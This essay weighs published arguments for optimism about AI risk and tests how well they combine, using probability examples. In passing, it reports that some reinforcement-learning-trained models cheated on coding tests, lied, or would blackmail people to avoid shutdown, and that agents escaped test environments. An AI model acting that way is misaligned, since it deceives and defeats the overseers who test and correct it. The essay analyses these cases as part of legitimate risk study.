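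In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023) describes the essay's purpose as dispelling fears about AI's risks. Andreessen (2023) addresses these fears one at a time, including the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society or take all the jobs. This list is structured differently from Cegłowski's. One good reason could be enough to show that AI won't kill everyone, but a reader who wants to be reassured about every fear needs every answer to be right.

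According to Point Nine's rejoinder, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, Andreessen's whole answer on extinction is that AI has no wants or goals because it isn't alive. This is a weak argument. A chess program isn't alive either, but it reliably steers towards checkmate, and the case for catastrophe needs only that kind of goal.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) defended OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research while people check the results. Leike gave five reasons for optimism: the evidence so far was favourable; researchers had to align only a system good enough to help with alignment; judging research is easier than producing it; researchers could measure their progress and so improve step by step; and language models would become capable enough. Apart from the first, these are mostly parts of one plan. An AI that can do research is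 little use if nobody can tell whether its work is sound. If the plan needs all four parts, and each has an independent 80% chance of holding, the plan has a 41% chance of working.

Leike's evidence that judging is easier than producing includes an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Leike also gives examples where judging is harder, such as telling whether a signature is genuine, and warns that a malicious AI might hide flaws that reviewers would struggle to find.

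In 2025 Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, published the most developed of the four lists. They spend much of it attacking Yudkowsky and Soares's case, including the "human drives" reply, but they also give two positive reasons for optimism. First, they argue that evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. So they expect developers to get roughly the values they train for, much as a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. Second, they argue that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, noticing problems and fixing them.

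### Lists that other people compiled

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compiled the longest list of sceptical arguments, though he rejects nearly all of them. His paper *AI Risk Skepticism* names 35 objections in six classes and answers most of them in a few sentences. He compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change, and he wrote the list to reduce scepticism, especially among AI researchers. Someone with that aim has no reason to leave out bad arguments, so a reader can't infer, as she could from an advocate's list, that the omitted arguments are weaker than the included ones. He mentions several of Cegłowski's arguments but says they are too weak to be worth describing.

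Many of the 35 arguments are not reasons to expect survival, and some are reasons to expect the opposite, so they can't all be counted as optimistic. "Let the smarter beings win" is the view that AI may replace humanity and that this would be good. "AI can't be safe" is a reason to think safety research is hopeless. "Keep it quiet" is about protecting research funding.

The *List of arguments against working on AI safety* on Issa Rice's wiki puts most of Yampolskiy's objections under one heading, "safety by default". That shortens the list, but the objections under the heading share a conclusion rather than a premise. They include both the claim that nobody can build human-level AI and the claim that engineers will make AI safe as they do with bridges. Building human-level AI would refute only the first.

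*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compiles arguments for a different reason. Critics of the case for catastrophe mostly wrote in newspapers and on social media, and few academics had stated the critics' arguments carefully. The paper reconstructs three of the most popular arguments, but doesn't attribute any of them entirely to one critic. One of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risk.

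The "distraction argument" is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and draws politicians away from present harms such as biased algorithms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such talk increases investment. Investment in generative AI grew roughly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Even if the argument were sound, it would show that talking about extinction does harm, not that extinction is unlikely. The "argument from human frailty" is that the danger comes from people instead of machines, which would not necessarily make the danger smaller. The third argument, "checkpoints for intervention", is that people will have chances to step in before a catastrophe. Only this argument, if right, would be a direct reason to think catastrophe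 less probable.

### What the reasons for optimism share

Sorted by premise, the items fall into a few groups.

| Premise | Items that need it |
|---|---|
| AI won't become powerful enough | Technical plateau; five of Cegłowski's arguments |
| Intelligence doesn't bring enough power | Cegłowski's cats and emus; Yampolskiy's "AI doesn't have a body" |
| Powerful AI won't want to harm people | Cegłowski's roommate; Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals; "superintelligence is benevolence" |
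| People will choose to stop | Cultural plateau |
| People will notice problems and fix them in time | Oversight; most of Leike's plan; Barnett and colleagues' comparison with cars; checkpoints for intervention |

The last premise has the most serious defenders. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* observes that sceptics often disagree with each other, since some think alignment is easy while others think it is hard but that people can control AI anyway. Both groups probably expect people to develop, test and improve superintelligence as they have other technologies. Alignment usually depends on this premise too, unless developers get an AI's goals right without needing to correct them.

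Suppose an optimist has three reasons for expecting survival, each with a 50% chance of being enough. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is enough is 87.5%. If all three need people to fix problems in time, which has a 60% chance, but are otherwise independent and each still has a 50% chance overall, the combined chance falls to 59.7%. It can't exceed 60%, because all three fail if people don't fix the problems in time.

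Some optimists deny that their case rests on as narrow a premise as critics suppose. In *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, a discussion of an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, a defender says the essay's arguments don't depend on future AI resembling today's language models. They depend only on "white-box" training, in which developers can directly adjust the inside of a network. This makes the case less fragile, but another participant still wants a reason to expect AI systems to help align their successors, beyond a feeling that step-by-step design should work.

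Nobody has tested the crucial part of the premise. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written by a researcher at Anthropic, says that most current models are pretty well aligned but that the difficult part will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Good results with weaker systems raise the chance of success, since bad results would have lowered it, but they raise it less than the same results with stronger systems would.

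### Weak, or strong and kind?

Optimistic lists often contain items that can't both be true. Yampolskiy's list includes both "superintelligence is impossible" and "superintelligence is benevolence". Both can reasonably appear on the list because they describe alternative ways to survive, so the contradiction alone doesn't show that someone was searching for reasons to be optimistic. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of staying weak, and a 60% chance of being harmless if it becomes strong. These two outcomes can't both happen, so their probabilities add, and the chance of survival through one or the other is 30% + 70% × 60% = 72%.

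A person can't consistently be confident of both outcomes, because they are mutually exclusive. Giving 80% to "AI will stay weak" and 80% to "AI will become strong and be kind" adds up to 160%, the same kind of error the physicians in Tel Aviv made. A person who loses confidence in one story also has to lower the total chance of survival. If new systems lower the chance that AI stays weak from 30% to 10%, the chance of survival drops from 72% to 64%. Getting back to 72% would require separate evidence that raises the chance that strong AI is harmless to 69%.

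An observation can also seem to support both stories when it supports only one. When an AI system does no damage, it may be too weak to do any, or it may be harmless by choice. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* expresses basic trust in current models, but mostly because they couldn't seize power if they tried. Trust of that kind supports only the first story, and it will disappear as AI gets stronger.

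When different people hold the conflicting views, a reader can't work out from the list how confident she should be. One sceptic expects AI to stay weak but thinks strong AI would be dangerous, while another expects strong AI and thinks it will be friendly. A reader who combines the reassuring half of each view ends up more optimistic than either sceptic, but she could just as easily combine the worrying halves.

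### Do optimists withdraw reasons that fail?

Leike's case is the best documented. In 2022 one of his reasons for optimism was that AI had not developed as he had feared. He had expected researchers to train agents from scratch to win games using reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful behaviour. Such agents would have learned little about human values, whereas language models had learned a great deal about them. Just after training, language models were also not agents with goals of their own.

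Then developers began to use much more reinforcement learning on language models. Leike recounts in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that several of the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied or were willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. In 2025 he became nervous enough to write a memo about it inside Anthropic, where he now worked. He later decided the memo had aged badly, because newer models behaved much better. Simple additions to the training data had reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by AI agents to almost nothing in Anthropic's tests. By January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

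So Leike kept his conclusion but replaced one of his reasons for it, which is what makes critics suspicious of pessimists. In his favour, his confidence fell when the evidence went against him, and his new reason rests on measurements that could have come out differently. But those measurements use one AI system to audit and another to judge the results, and Leike calls the method very imperfect. The agents that escaped from test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI also show that fixing one kind of misbehaviour doesn't rule out others. Leike still considers the alignment of superintelligence unsolved.

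A commenter on his essay raised a problem for the whole plan of automating alignment research. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one AI model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. Their results would only appear robust, as the biologists' models of group selection did.

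Another optimist has withdrawn a list without changing its conclusion. *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, a long LessWrong post, now has a note in its title that reads "I don't endorse this version" and promises a new one. One commenter had called the post absurdly overconfident, and thought such arguments could support a risk of extinction anywhere from 10% to 90% but nothing more extreme. Andreessen seems to have changed his emphasis instead. According to the notes for an interview on the podcast Latent Space, he discussed AI agents and self-improvement, and argued that the messy reality of eight billion people will slow everything down. This reason for calm differs from his claim that AI has no goals, and it could be true even if AI has them.

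Some reasons for optimism keep circulating. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats the argument about Hawking's cat and Cegłowski's remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment", but omits the qualifier he included in 2016, "given our current technology". The omission matters because researchers now run experiments on whether AI models deceive, cheat or resist being shut down.

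### Does an optimist need a survival story?

Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of merely criticising arguments for doom. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance. To keep doom at or below 5%, she must give alignment and oversight together at least 75%, which they consider a strong opinion. But 75% is the chance that at least one of the two works, and two layers at 50% each are enough to reach it. If all four layers have the same chance, keeping doom at 5% takes about 53% per layer, 1% takes 68%, and 0.1% takes 82%. They are right that near-certainty of survival requires a lot of confidence, but keeping doom to a few per cent doesn't.

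An optimist can also reject the demand for reasons. Barnett and colleagues imagine a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, there is no reason to expect one, so nobody needs a theory of why the cookies are safe. Barnett and colleagues find it just as implausible that today's friendly AI systems secretly have malicious motives, since nobody has specific evidence of that either.

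This reply is good but limited. Someone who gave doom a 1% chance before hearing any arguments for it should stay at 1% if those arguments all turn out to be worthless, even if she has no idea which layer will save humanity. However, her conclusion then depends entirely on her starting estimate. People can base a low estimate of the danger from a cookie on the many harmless ones they have met, but nobody has any experience of AI systems more capable than humanity.

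She can still use the four stories to check whether her opinions are consistent. Suppose she gives doom a 1% chance, but gives each of the four layers at most a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed. Her figures for the layers imply at least a 6.25% chance of doom, unless she believes in some fifth way to survive. She can resolve the contradiction by raising her estimate for a layer or her estimate of doom, but the exercise doesn't determine which she should change.

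Another reply, which *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes from Skeptics Society founder Michael Shermer, is that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events, so one failure anywhere in the chain would prevent the apocalypse. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many pathways to a dangerous AI. That proves little, since infinitely many pathways can have a tiny total probability. His better answer is that someone might build a dangerous AI on purpose, and many of the reassuring arguments assume that developers want their systems to be safe.

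The main substantive disagreement is over whether fixing problems as they appear can work indefinitely. Barnett and colleagues point out that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They say AI systems will pass through a similar stage, in which people can learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that even small risks accumulate over thousands of years. A risk of 0.1% a year, if each year is independent, adds up to 63% over a thousand years. If the risk instead started at 0.1% and safety measures made it 1% smaller each year, the total would never exceed about 10%. Cappelen and colleagues expect the annual risk to fluctuate, because each new ability may arrive before anyone has learned to control it, whereas optimists who rely on the history of cars and planes expect it to fall.

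The burden of proof is different when the question is whether to build a system. Leike wrote in 2022, while arguing for optimism, that developers always have to show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, and Yampolskiy likewise compares AI to any other product whose makers must show that it is safe. Neither doubting every argument for doom nor being moderately optimistic meets that standard. Dalrymple, a researcher described in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, finds current models more aligned than he expected, but his lowest estimate of existential risk from AI is still 5%.
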